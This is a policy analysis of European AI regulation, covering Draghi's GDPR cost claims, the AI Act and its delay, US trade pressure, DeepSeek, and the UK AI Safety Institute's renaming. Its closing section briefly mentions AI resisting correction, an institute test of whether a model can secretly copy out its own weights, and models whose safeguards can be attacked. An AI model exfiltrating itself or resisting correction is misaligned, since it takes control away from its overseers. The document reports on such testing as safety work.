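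Draghi said that training AI models takes vast amounts of public web data, and that legal uncertainty over its use was slowing Europe down. He said research showed that the GDPR had made data about 20 per cent more expensive for European firms than for their American peers.

The figure matches a 2024 study by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, which *The future of European competitiveness* cites in a footnote. The study uses records from a large, unnamed cloud provider showing how much data each customer stored and how much computing it bought between 2015 and 2021. The main sample has 37,304 firms, 48 per cent of them European. The researchers counted a firm as European if it used only data centres in Europe before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and as American if it used only data centres in the United States. British firms count as European.

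They then compared how the two groups changed, matching firms by industry and earlier cloud use. The method, difference-in-differences, is valid only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the new law, as they had before it. Relative to where each group had started, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing than the American ones two years after the GDPR took effect.

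None of this is a price. To get one, Demirer and colleagues treated data and computing as two ingredients that firms combine to produce useful information. When data gets more expensive, a firm shifts towards computing, and the size of the shift depends on how easily one can replace the other. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(C/D) = a + σ log(p_D/p_C) + σ log(1 + λ)

C is the amount of computing, D is the amount of data, and p_C and p_D are their prices. The term a covers differences between firms and industries, and σ measures how easily firms can substitute between computing and data. The researchers put σ at 0.32 to 0.44, so firms cannot substitute much. The term λ is the hidden extra cost of holding data under the GDPR, such as security measures, record-keeping and the risk of fines. The researchers worked out how large λ must have been to explain the shift they saw.

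The average was 20 per cent in the 2024 version, according to the abstract quoted by Demirer and colleagues, and 22.4 per cent in the revision of February 2026. So Draghi reported the number correctly. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so the percentage effect gets smaller as the measure widens from data costs to total costs.

| Estimate in the 2026 revision | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
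|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing combined | 5.32% | 3.28% | 2.47% |
| Share of data and computing in production costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The last row is roughly the product of the two above it, and adds up to €18.1 billion a year across all EU firms in these industries. That is a large sum, but even in software costs rise by well under 1 per cent, while European productivity is more than 20 per cent below the American level. In fairness to Draghi, the 2024 abstract said only that the effect on production costs varied widely. The range of 0.1 to 0.6 per cent appears in the revised abstract, published after his speech.

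The study also excludes multinational firms and does not measure effects on innovation, where the damage could be greater. Demirer and colleagues cite other research which found that the GDPR reduced investment in technology ventures, drove some apps off the market and discouraged developers from making new ones. The study does not put a value on the privacy people gained, either. Some of the fall in stored data may have been the law's purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that the law may have ended some wasteful practices.

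The research covers the data that ordinary firms kept in the cloud, and doesn't examine collecting text from the web to train AI. Its main comparison also ends in March 2020, before the boom in large language models. This difference in subject is its biggest limitation as support for Draghi's speech. He may be right that legal uncertainty delays European developers, but this research isn't evidence for that claim.

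### Did regulation cause the gap?

A short Bruegel commentary finds "no convincing evidence" that protecting fundamental rights explains the weak performance of European AI markets. Its main argument is that Europe was already behind before the GDPR and the AI Act existed. In 2003 Europe accounted for 22 per cent of the world's spending on high-tech research and development, and the United States for 55 per cent. Ten years later the shares were 18 and 53 per cent. Europe had concentrated on medium-technology industries such as cars.

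Draghi's own figures show that European productivity began to slip against the American level in the mid-1990s and that most of the gap in income per person existed by 2002, long before the AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024, five weeks before he published his report. Its first duties applied in February 2025, so no company had yet had to comply with any of it when he cited it as a burden on innovation. Investors could have reacted to the law in advance, but Demirer and colleagues found little sign that firms changed their use of data before the GDPR took effect.

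Bruegel's argument about dates rules out two particular laws as the original cause of the productivity gap, but older rules may have contributed to it, and newer ones may make it worse. Before the GDPR, the EU had a data protection directive dating from 1995, the year European productivity peaked relative to American productivity. The coincidence doesn't prove that the directive caused the gap, but it does mean that the gap didn't open in a Europe without privacy rules.

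Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a broader alternative explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes America's lead to its large unified market, deep capital markets, forgiving bankruptcy laws, tolerance of risk and ability to attract talent from abroad. Draghi's report contains evidence for much of this list. The EU raises 5 per cent of the world's venture capital funds and the United States 52 per cent. Each year the EU also produces about 850 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics per million inhabitants, against more than 1,100 in the United States, and it loses some of its best people to better jobs overseas.

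American companies have to follow EU rules when they sell in Europe, yet they still dominate its cloud market, which is another difficulty for the regulatory explanation. Draghi would answer that they can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers. The GDPR study supports him, since the cost of data rose by about 29 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14 per cent for the largest. An American start-up can also grow large at home before it has to deal with European law, which a European start-up faces from the beginning.

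Other critics of regulation's costs put less weight on any single rule. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a paper from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, names constant change and complexity as the chief obstacle to innovation, followed by the principle that companies must prove a product safe before anyone can use it. Part of its evidence is Draghi's count of laws and regulators, so it doesn't independently confirm his argument. The complaint about proving safety fits the AI Act badly, because most AI systems carry almost no new duties under it. The complaint about constant change counts against delaying the Act, since every amendment is another change for companies to follow.

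Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* identifies a staffing problem. The Act requires every member state to have authorities whose staff understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights in depth. EU officials already report trouble filling such posts in Brussels, and small countries and regions will find it harder still. If the authorities lack expertise, companies may wait longer for answers and get different ones in different countries. That would be a reason to have fewer, better-staffed authorities, which could be done while keeping the Act's duties.

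The most specific evidence comes from *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee. It examined how the Act fits with laws such as the GDPR, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The study concludes that each law is well targeted on its own, but that together they create significant complexity. This supports Draghi's complaint about overlaps, but not the idea that the EU should leave these matters unregulated.

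Fragmentation is also partly a legal problem, so "regulation" and "other factors" overlap as explanations. Much of Draghi's criticism of the GDPR is that it lets national governments set their own rules in 15 areas and that national authorities enforce it differently. More uniform European law would address both problems. The AI Act replaces what might otherwise have been 27 national AI laws, and the AI Liability Directive would have brought some national rules on compensation closer together. A company struggling with 27 sets of rules gains little if the EU abandons a common set and national governments write their own.

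Europe still trails in AI, but investment is growing. Draghi said in his speech that the United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. Investment in European AI start-ups rose by more than 50 per cent year on year in early 2025, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Impact of AI Adoption and Innovation on EU Global Competitiveness* (2025), a presentation to an EU advisory body. A rise of that size on Europe's 2023 total of $8 billion would still leave it far below the American total for 2023.

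The same presentation estimated that about 13 per cent of EU firms used AI by mid-2025, up from the 11 per cent in Draghi's report. In 2023, 30 per cent of large EU businesses had adopted it, but only 7 per cent of small and medium-sized ones had. By September 2025 Draghi put adoption among the smaller firms at 13 to 21 per cent. He also cited a European Investment Bank finding that European firms were adopting advanced technologies at close to the American pace, though from a lower base.

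Adoption therefore rose while the AI Act was coming into force. This doesn't show that the Act is harmless, since AI was improving quickly and the high-risk duties had not begun. The effect of those duties on a firm that sorts job applications, or on a hospital that buys diagnostic software, can so far only be forecast. Researchers will be able to measure it, as Demirer and colleagues measured the GDPR's effect, only after the first of those duties start to apply in December 2027.

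## Rivalry with China and pressure from the United States

The Commission was already turning Draghi's report into a programme by 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and Donald Trump returned to the White House. So neither event can have started the simplification of EU rules, though either could have sped it up or steered it towards AI. DeepSeek showed Europeans that they had one more rival, while the American government made demands and threatened tariffs if Europe refused them.

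### How European leaders took DeepSeek's success

R1 came as a shock largely because it seemed cheap. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million, not counting salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. It also let anyone download R1 and build on it. European officials could see a threat in a Chinese company giving away a model close to the best American ones, but they could also be encouraged that a company with limited access to advanced American chips had nearly caught up with much richer competitors.

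Some officials who treated DeepSeek as a threat used existing rules against it. Ten days after the release, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company under the GDPR to stop processing Italians' personal data. In that case, worry about Chinese AI led a regulator to enforce European law, the opposite of what the China-rivalry argument recommends.

Ursula von der Leyen was more hopeful. At the Paris summit on 11 February, she rejected the idea that Europe was too late and said that "global leadership is still up for grabs" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She didn't mention DeepSeek, but parts of the speech fit the lesson a latecomer could have drawn from it. She praised open-source software because it spreads quickly, and she wanted developers to compete more on innovation and less on money and access to chips. She also thought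 that Europe should concentrate on using AI in industry, where Europe has its own data and know-how, and stop chasing other countries' strengths.

But her spending plans suggest that R1 had not convinced the Commission that clever engineering could replace computing power. She announced InvestAI, a programme meant to raise €200 billion, which Euronews reported as a bid to catch up with the United States and China. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), it includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models. The total depended on €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged through a separate initiative, to which the Commission was adding €50 billion.

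Von der Leyen defended the AI Act, saying that people have to trust AI, that safety is in the interest of business, and that the Act replaces 27 national sets of rules with one. She then promised to cut red tape, but gave no details and did not connect the promise to China, although the Commission published its list of withdrawals that same evening.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, went further on both money and rules. Shortly before the summit he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, mostly from private and foreign investors, and compared it to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Trump had presented in January. He also offered investors France's large supply of nuclear electricity. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) quotes his reply to Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill": "plug, baby,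 plug". Macron promised simpler rules and said that Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. Of the European leaders discussed here, he came closest to using the AI race as a reason for weaker regulation. But "the rest of the world" covers the United States at least as well as China, and he was describing Europe's loss of investment and speed, which belongs to the growth argument.

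Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke more directly about power, telling The Guardian before the summit that "western, liberal, democratic" countries should lead in AI. Someone can accept this first half of the China-rivalry argument and reasonably reject the second half, about rules. A minister who fears hostile states has good reason to find out whether a new model would help them build weapons or break into computer systems, which is the kind of test AISI was set up to run.

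Kyle could have argued that British rules might affect who leads in AI, because Google DeepMind, one of the strongest developers, has its headquarters in London, and the planned British bill was aimed at the companies that make the most powerful models, nearly all of them American. It is hard to tell whether his remark reflected worry about China or a wish to please Washington, since for Britain, helping "western" countries to lead mostly means helping American companies.

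R1 would in any case have been a poor argument for cutting safety rules, because DeepSeek built it in a country that regulates AI. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, and in practice most companies must put a chatbot through an official security assessment before they offer it to the public. Those rules serve censorship as well as safety, so they are not a model for Europe, but DeepSeek's success shows that a company can approach the frontier under heavy regulation.

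The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, points the same way. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each token, or fragment of text, and that it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the computation set as the Act's threshold, and the further training that turned V3 into R1 probably did not close the gap. A European company that copied DeepSeek's methods could therefore build a similar model without automatically taking on the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, although the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to them. The threshold is therefore unlikely to stop Europe from repeating what DeepSeek did, though someone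 worried about safety might conclude that it is too high.

### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke on the same day as von der Leyen. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described his speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance made several arguments, which bear on the AI Act in different ways.

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), US Vice President JD Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He then listed four aims of the Trump administration: to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the first choice of foreign buyers, to avoid regulation that would kill the industry as it takes off, to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to use AI to create jobs for American workers.

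Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would run on chips designed and made in the United States. He also offered other countries partnership, on condition that international regulation encourages AI "rather than strangles it". He was promoting American products to potential buyers. Von der Leyen and Macron wanted Europe to build its own AI, and a rule that made American products harder to sell in Europe might help with that.

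His economic argument was that America leads because it has left developers free to experiment. As evidence, he cited an estimate that the world will spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States. A forecast of where money will go cannot show why it goes there. Repealing the whole AI Act would not by itself give Europe the capital markets and unified home market that Draghi and Bradford both stress.

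Vance's complaints about the GDPR were better founded. He said that it burdens small companies, as Demirer and colleagues also found, and that some companies block European users to avoid it. He added that politicians should be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors. This is a fair warning about regulation in general, but it applies poorly to the AI Act's extra duties for powerful models, since few start-ups can afford to train a model that large. It is also hard to reconcile with his objection to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that operate abroad, since those companies are mostly the dominant ones.

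The only real threat in Vance's speech concerned the treatment of American technology companies. He invited other countries to follow America's approach to AI "if it makes sense for your nations", but said that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules on its technology companies. He named two European laws, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. He did not mention the AI Act. A European official could have concluded that the United States might retaliate over rules on social media but would only disapprove of the AI Act's rules on hiring software.

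Much of his objection to the DSA was unrelated to competitiveness. He accused European regulators of policing opinions in the name of fighting misinformation, and he mocked American image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. Removing all of the AI Act's safety duties would not have addressed that complaint.

Late in the speech, Vance said that some authoritarian states had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the United States would protect its chips and models from them. He warned that buying their cheap, subsidised technology, from security cameras to 5G networks, would chain a country "to an authoritarian master" that wants to seize its information infrastructure. If a deal seemed too good to be true, he said, people should remember that users of a free product are themselves the product. He never named China or DeepSeek,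 but the Chinese company had released a free model three weeks earlier, and his listeners almost certainly understood the reference.

As a remedy, Vance proposed buying from America and helping to guard its technology. He did not claim that European safety rules would help China win. He came closest in a passage about power stations and chip factories, when he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win "the AI future". According to the version posted online as *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), he allowed at the end that some worries about safety were legitimate but asked governments to concentrate on the opportunity. He thought holding back would endanger the political project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. Vance thus argued for lighter rules on grounds of growth and against Chinese products on grounds of security, but listeners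 have to combine the two to get the China-rivalry argument for lighter rules.

His security argument, that a foreign supplier may use its technology to control its customers, was also risky for an American to make in Europe, because it could apply to the United States too. Mügge and Saari use the same reasoning when they ask what would happen if Trump blocked security updates to European computers.

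### From warnings to tariffs

Ten days after the speech, Trump made part of it official policy. In *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025), a memorandum to his trade and finance officials, he said the United States would respond with tariffs and other measures when a foreign government's fines, taxes or regulations placed a discriminatory or disproportionate burden on American companies. He told officials to consider any rule that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, wording broad enough to include the AI Act.

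The specific orders were narrower. They required the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, to decide whether to reopen investigations into digital services taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. These taxes are charged on the revenue of large online companies. Officials were also to investigate whether British or EU rules led American companies to restrict free speech, and to set up a way for American businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025), a law firm's briefing, adds that the accompanying fact sheet singled out the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and customers.

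Trump mentioned neither China nor the AI Act in the memorandum. He signed it on 21 February, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and Kyle had renamed AISI. The memorandum therefore cannot have prompted either decision, though officials could have seen it coming. Trump's first administration had opened its investigations into digital services taxes in 2019 and 2020, and according to Skadden it settled them without imposing tariffs.

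American officials sometimes targeted the AI Act directly. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The code tells companies how to comply with the Act's duties on such models, so the mission was intervening on safety rules in the strict sense. The Commission still published the code in July, and the duties took effect on schedule in August.

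By then the EU was under heavy pressure from the United States over trade in general. In late July the two sides announced the outline of a deal at Trump's golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland, and on 21 August they published the details in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). Most EU exports to the United States would face a 15 per cent tariff. The German Marshall Fund (2025), an American research institute, noted that the framework was not legally binding and that its terms could still change, which left Washington room to demand further concessions.

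A dispute over digital rules helped delay the statement, according to a Financial Times report cited by Brussels Signal (2025). The Americans wanted to treat the rules as trade barriers, while the Europeans wanted to keep them out of the negotiations. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) reported that the final text omits the American demands on the DSA and the DMA. Both sides promised only "to address unjustified digital trade barriers". Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the bloc's digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks" and remained untouched.

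Both sides could accept the word "unjustified". The Commission holds that its laws are justified, so it had promised nothing about them, but an American negotiator could quote the same sentence as a commitment to change them. CCIA (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the statement as a first step and urged both governments to keep working on digital barriers.

The EU made one definite digital concession. It confirmed that it would not adopt or maintain network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge the services that send the most traffic over their networks, such as video platforms. Šefčovič's statement was accurate about existing laws, its subject, but the EU had also agreed to limit what it might do in future. Governments under pressure usually find it easier to give up a measure they have only considered than one they have passed. Anyone who suspects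 that American pressure helped to end the AI Liability Directive, which was also only a proposal, could cite the fees as a precedent, though the concession does not prove that it did.

The truce on digital rules lasted about two weeks. On 5 September, after the EU fined Google for favouring its own advertising technology, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (The Washington Times, 2025). This section allows the United States to impose tariffs and other penalties on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

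### What the EU defended

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, together with a second proposal that would loosen the GDPR. In *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, MacCarthy and Propp (2025) considered whether Trump had forced the Commission to change course and concluded that he mostly had not. Their main evidence is that the package did not touch the DSA or the DMA, the two laws that Washington attacked most. In the same week the Commission opened investigations into whether to put Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA's stricter rules.

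The European Commission continued to act against American technology companies in December. On the 3rd it opened a competition case against Meta over other companies' access to WhatsApp for their AI products, on the 5th it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the DSA, and on the 8th it began to investigate Google's use of publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI. MacCarthy and Propp conclude that the omnibus came mainly from "home-grown fears" that digital rules hold back European companies.

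The timing of the fine on X is good evidence that the Commission was not simply trying to please Washington, because a fine at that moment risked retaliation. The evidence is weaker for the AI Act. The Commission might have cared less about the Act and offered to delay it to gain some goodwill while it defended the DSA and the DMA. But anyone who holds this view has to explain why the Commission delayed the high-risk rules, which also cover European companies such as a German maker of medical devices or a French seller of hiring software, and left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Most of the companies with the largest such models are American, and American diplomats had complained about the code that accompanies those duties.

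If the Commission hoped for goodwill, it got little. In mid-December, about a month after the proposal, the USTR threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services" in response to European lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. According to TechInformed, the European companies the USTR named included Siemens, Spotify, SAP and Mistral, the French developer that is Europe's best-known maker of large language models. Mistral is central to the plan for European alternatives to American AI, so its inclusion shows how trade pressure can affect European AI policy even when the dispute is about something else. A Commission spokesperson replied that EU technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies". Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported that the administration was already preparing a Section 301 investigation.

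The EU's public position changed little. Its officials said from the start of the tariff dispute that digital laws were not part of the trade talks, and Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, denied that American pressure had led to the decisions of February 2025. In practice, its position softened. In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". The quotation comes from ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), which argues for retaliation if the talks fail. The talks do not show that the EU agreed to change the DMA, but a government that refuses to negotiate over a law does not usually discuss it with the country that wants it changed.

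The dispute worsened in the summer of 2026, as the EU was finishing the omnibus. In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported a letter from 25 members of Congress calling for trade investigations. Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million under the DMA for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The next day Trump announced an investigation into what he called the "robbing" of American companies, and predicted that the EU would have to reverse the fines and would face a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

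That announcement came three days before the omnibus entered into force. The EU had by then delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules by at least a year, but Trump's complaint was still about fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. The delay did not settle the dispute with the US government because it concerned rules that the government had seldom mentioned.

The most recent American step has no direct link to digital law. On 25 November 2026 the USTR (2026) ruled that manufacturing practices in 14 economies, including the EU and China, were unreasonable and restricted American commerce. The complaint is about "structural excess capacity", meaning that subsidies keep factories producing so much that they undercut American manufacturers (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). The proposed tariff is 15 per cent on EU goods, the baseline rate agreed in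 2025, and 20 per cent on most Chinese goods. The public can comment until 5 January 2027 (Financial News, 2026, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*). Europeans who expected to be treated as allies against China may notice that the proposed rate for their goods is only five percentage points below the rate for most Chinese goods.

### China at second hand

Rivalry with China can affect European rules even if no European official is afraid of China. American politicians say they must beat China to advanced AI, so they remove rules at home and object to foreign rules that burden American companies. European governments then respond to this American pressure. A Commission official might talk only about tariffs and American competitors, even though Chinese progress would be part of the reason for the decision.

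The United States could push Europe to loosen its rules through threats, but it can also do so without them. If the United States deregulates because of China, a European start-up will compare its own paperwork with that of an American competitor and complain to its government, which strengthens the argument that loosening rules would help growth, even if the American government says nothing. American conduct can also frighten Europeans into wanting technology of their own. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, in the same week as the omnibus, Macron said that Europe must not become a "vassal" in the digital rivalry between the United States and China. MacCarthy and Propp think the omnibus aimed to jump-start a European technology industry, so some of its supporters may have seen loosening rules as a way to resist the United States.

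There is plenty of evidence that Washington sees AI in these terms. *Winning the Race*, the action plan that Vance promised in Paris, appeared in July 2025 with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. That race is much less clearly connected to the pressure on Europe. Trump's complaints in the February memorandum were about money, sovereignty and free speech, and his dispute with Europe over digital taxes began in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made AI a major political subject. He would probably have objected to a fine of €890 million on Google even if China had no AI industry. An indirect effect of the rivalry with China is therefore more plausible for the general mood of deregulation than for the tariff threats, which have other causes.

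Documents from before the decisions would be the most useful evidence for telling this indirect influence from direct fear of China. Officials who feared China would have asked for assessments of Chinese models, or for estimates of how much a given rule held Europe back against Chinese developers. Officials who were responding to Washington would have discussed tariffs, meetings with American diplomats or the complaints of American companies. Public speeches are much less useful because Vance had asked Europeans to warn about authoritarian technology, so a minister might do so out of conviction or to please him. Restrictions on Chinese products are also less useful, since governments would adopt them for either reason.

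Timing can help distinguish rivalry with China from pressure from the United States if the two change at different times. In early 2025 both arrived on the same day, so the dates in that period alone are not enough to tell them apart.

In early 2026, while the Parliament and the Council were still working on the omnibus, the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for one of Washington's main threats, while Chinese developers were no weaker than before. If fear of those tariffs had been holding the majority for delay together, some governments or members of Parliament should have changed sides. The omnibus still passed in June. This counts only somewhat against the explanation that American pressure caused the delay, because Trump had quickly introduced a temporary 10 per cent global tariff, other trade laws still allowed him to impose more,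 and Europeans had good reason to expect that he would use them.

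## From safety to security: the renaming of the British institute

In Munich on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute, three days after JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Some journalists concluded that Britain was following the American lead. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the government had hinted earlier that week, by refusing to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, that Britain, like America, would rely on innovation unhampered by regulation, and the new name reinforced that hint. But the institute kept doing most of its old work, which weakens this reading.

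### Safety and security

In ordinary engineering, safety concerns harm that nobody intends. A hiring program that marks down women because it learned from an employer's past decisions is unsafe in this sense, and so is a medical chatbot that invents a dose. Loss of control is also a safety problem, because the makers of an AI system that resists correction did not want it to do so. Security concerns people who mean harm, such as fraudsters, hackers and hostile states. Engineers can find many causes of accidents by trying a system out under normal conditions, but security requires different tests because attackers look for inputs that the engineers never tried.

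The term "AI safety" has never been limited to its narrower meaning. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, for the 2023 summit, listed two priorities: loss of control and misuse, for example in biological or cyber-attacks. So the government already treated deliberate attacks as a safety issue.

Many dangers are matters of both safety and security. AISI has built a test of whether a model can secretly copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while carrying out a legitimate task. This would be theft if a spy had told the model to do it, and loss of control if the model did it unprompted. A developer would want much the same monitoring in either case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, treats loss of control as a threat to national security as well as to society.

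Bias is much harder to describe as a security problem, because there is usually no attacker and the people it harms may never find out. An institute that really moved from safety to security would therefore keep its work on misuse and drop its work on bias. It might or might not keep its work on loss of control.

### The press release, the speech and the letter

The government explained the change in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and in a speech on the same day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The three texts overlap, but their differences explain some of the confusion about what had changed.

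| Point | Press release | Speech | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI will not work on bias or freedom of speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New criminal misuse team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work with the defence laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models from any country | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of losing control of AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Economic growth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement with Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
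| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No |
| Democratic leadership in AI | No | Yes | No |
| Testing is no barrier to market access | No | Yes | No |

Bias had been part of AISI's remit since Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed bias and misinformation among the harms the institute would explore, and ministers told the UK Parliament much the same. Neither list included freedom of speech. Kyle may have been referring to the work on misinformation, or promising to stay out of a subject that AISI had never entered. An American official who shared the complaints Vance made in Paris would have welcomed either promise.

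The government also gave two accounts of whether dropping bias was a change. The press release described it in the future tense, as part of a new and clearer focus. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" bias. Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department were addressing bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for discrimination. The scheme is useful, but it does not test the most advanced models for bias before their release, as AISI could have done.

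The additions were more concrete. The criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on crimes including fraud and using AI to make child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess AI's scientific abilities that could have both peaceful and military uses. Kyle instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

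Loss of control remained part of AISI's work, although the press release gave no indication of this. In Munich, Kyle listed the undermining of human control among the subjects AISI's scientists were studying. He cited the warning in the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come "from the models themselves". Losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, he said, and "must be avoided at all costs". He repeated Bengio's warning to Onwurah. Computing may have relied on the press release alone when it reported that AISI would drop the risks of AI along with bias and free speech.

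Kyle also said that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards and that the existing safeguards were not good enough. These statements make it unlikely that he wanted to play down the dangers of AI.

### What growth and rivalry had to do with it

Growth comes up repeatedly in the press release, starting with its title. But in Munich Kyle used growth to argue for testing, which is nearly the reverse of the growth argument against the AI Act. He said that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, and that the faster the government made the country safe, the faster people could benefit. His argument resembles von der Leyen's defence of the AI Act in Paris, though AISI's tests, unlike the Act's requirements, were voluntary.

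Kyle stressed that difference, saying that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and did not block innovation. This was accurate for AISI, but companies could also have heard it as a hint about the planned AI bill.

The agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was more plainly linked to growth. Anthropic and the government would share ideas on how AI could improve public services and scientific research, and the government wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped to explore how Claude could help British agencies and promised to keep working with AISI. The department responsible for AISI was thus looking for business partners among the companies whose models AISI tests. This gives the department a reason to avoid quarrels with those companies, though it does not prove that anyone softened a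 test.

Kyle used DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI can advance, and did not describe it as a threat. Later in the speech he said that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise models from every jurisdiction. He singled out no country for scrutiny, but the instruction to test open as well as closed models fits DeepSeek's open model well. If DeepSeek influenced that instruction, it led to more testing.

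He finished by urging democracies to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI", as he had in his Guardian interview. In Munich he argued that governments need a deep understanding of the technology, which is an argument for a larger AISI. He did not use the appeal to argue against rules on either occasion.

The letter to Onwurah contains none of this. But Kyle mentioned both growth and democratic leadership in his written statement to Parliament on the same day, so he did not reserve them for foreign audiences and investors.

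### Was the institute always about security?

Kyle said in the press release that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". The team's work before 2025 is good evidence for Hogarth's claim. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the body that became AISI, introduced its mission with two examples: AI that writes software well enough to threaten cybersecurity and AI that models biology well enough to help with weapons. In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth (2023) announced an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. In April 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, the team tested public models in four areas (cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems), none of which was bias.

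But the AI Safety Institute's remit also included harm to society, and the institute had begun to study it. In early 2024 it announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead this research. Hogarth was therefore right about most of the institute's published tests, but less so about the remit ministers had given it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the loss of that wider job. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had promised to address a range of harms through AISI and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. If he is right, dropping the focus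 on bias could slow the adoption of AI that Kyle wanted to speed up.

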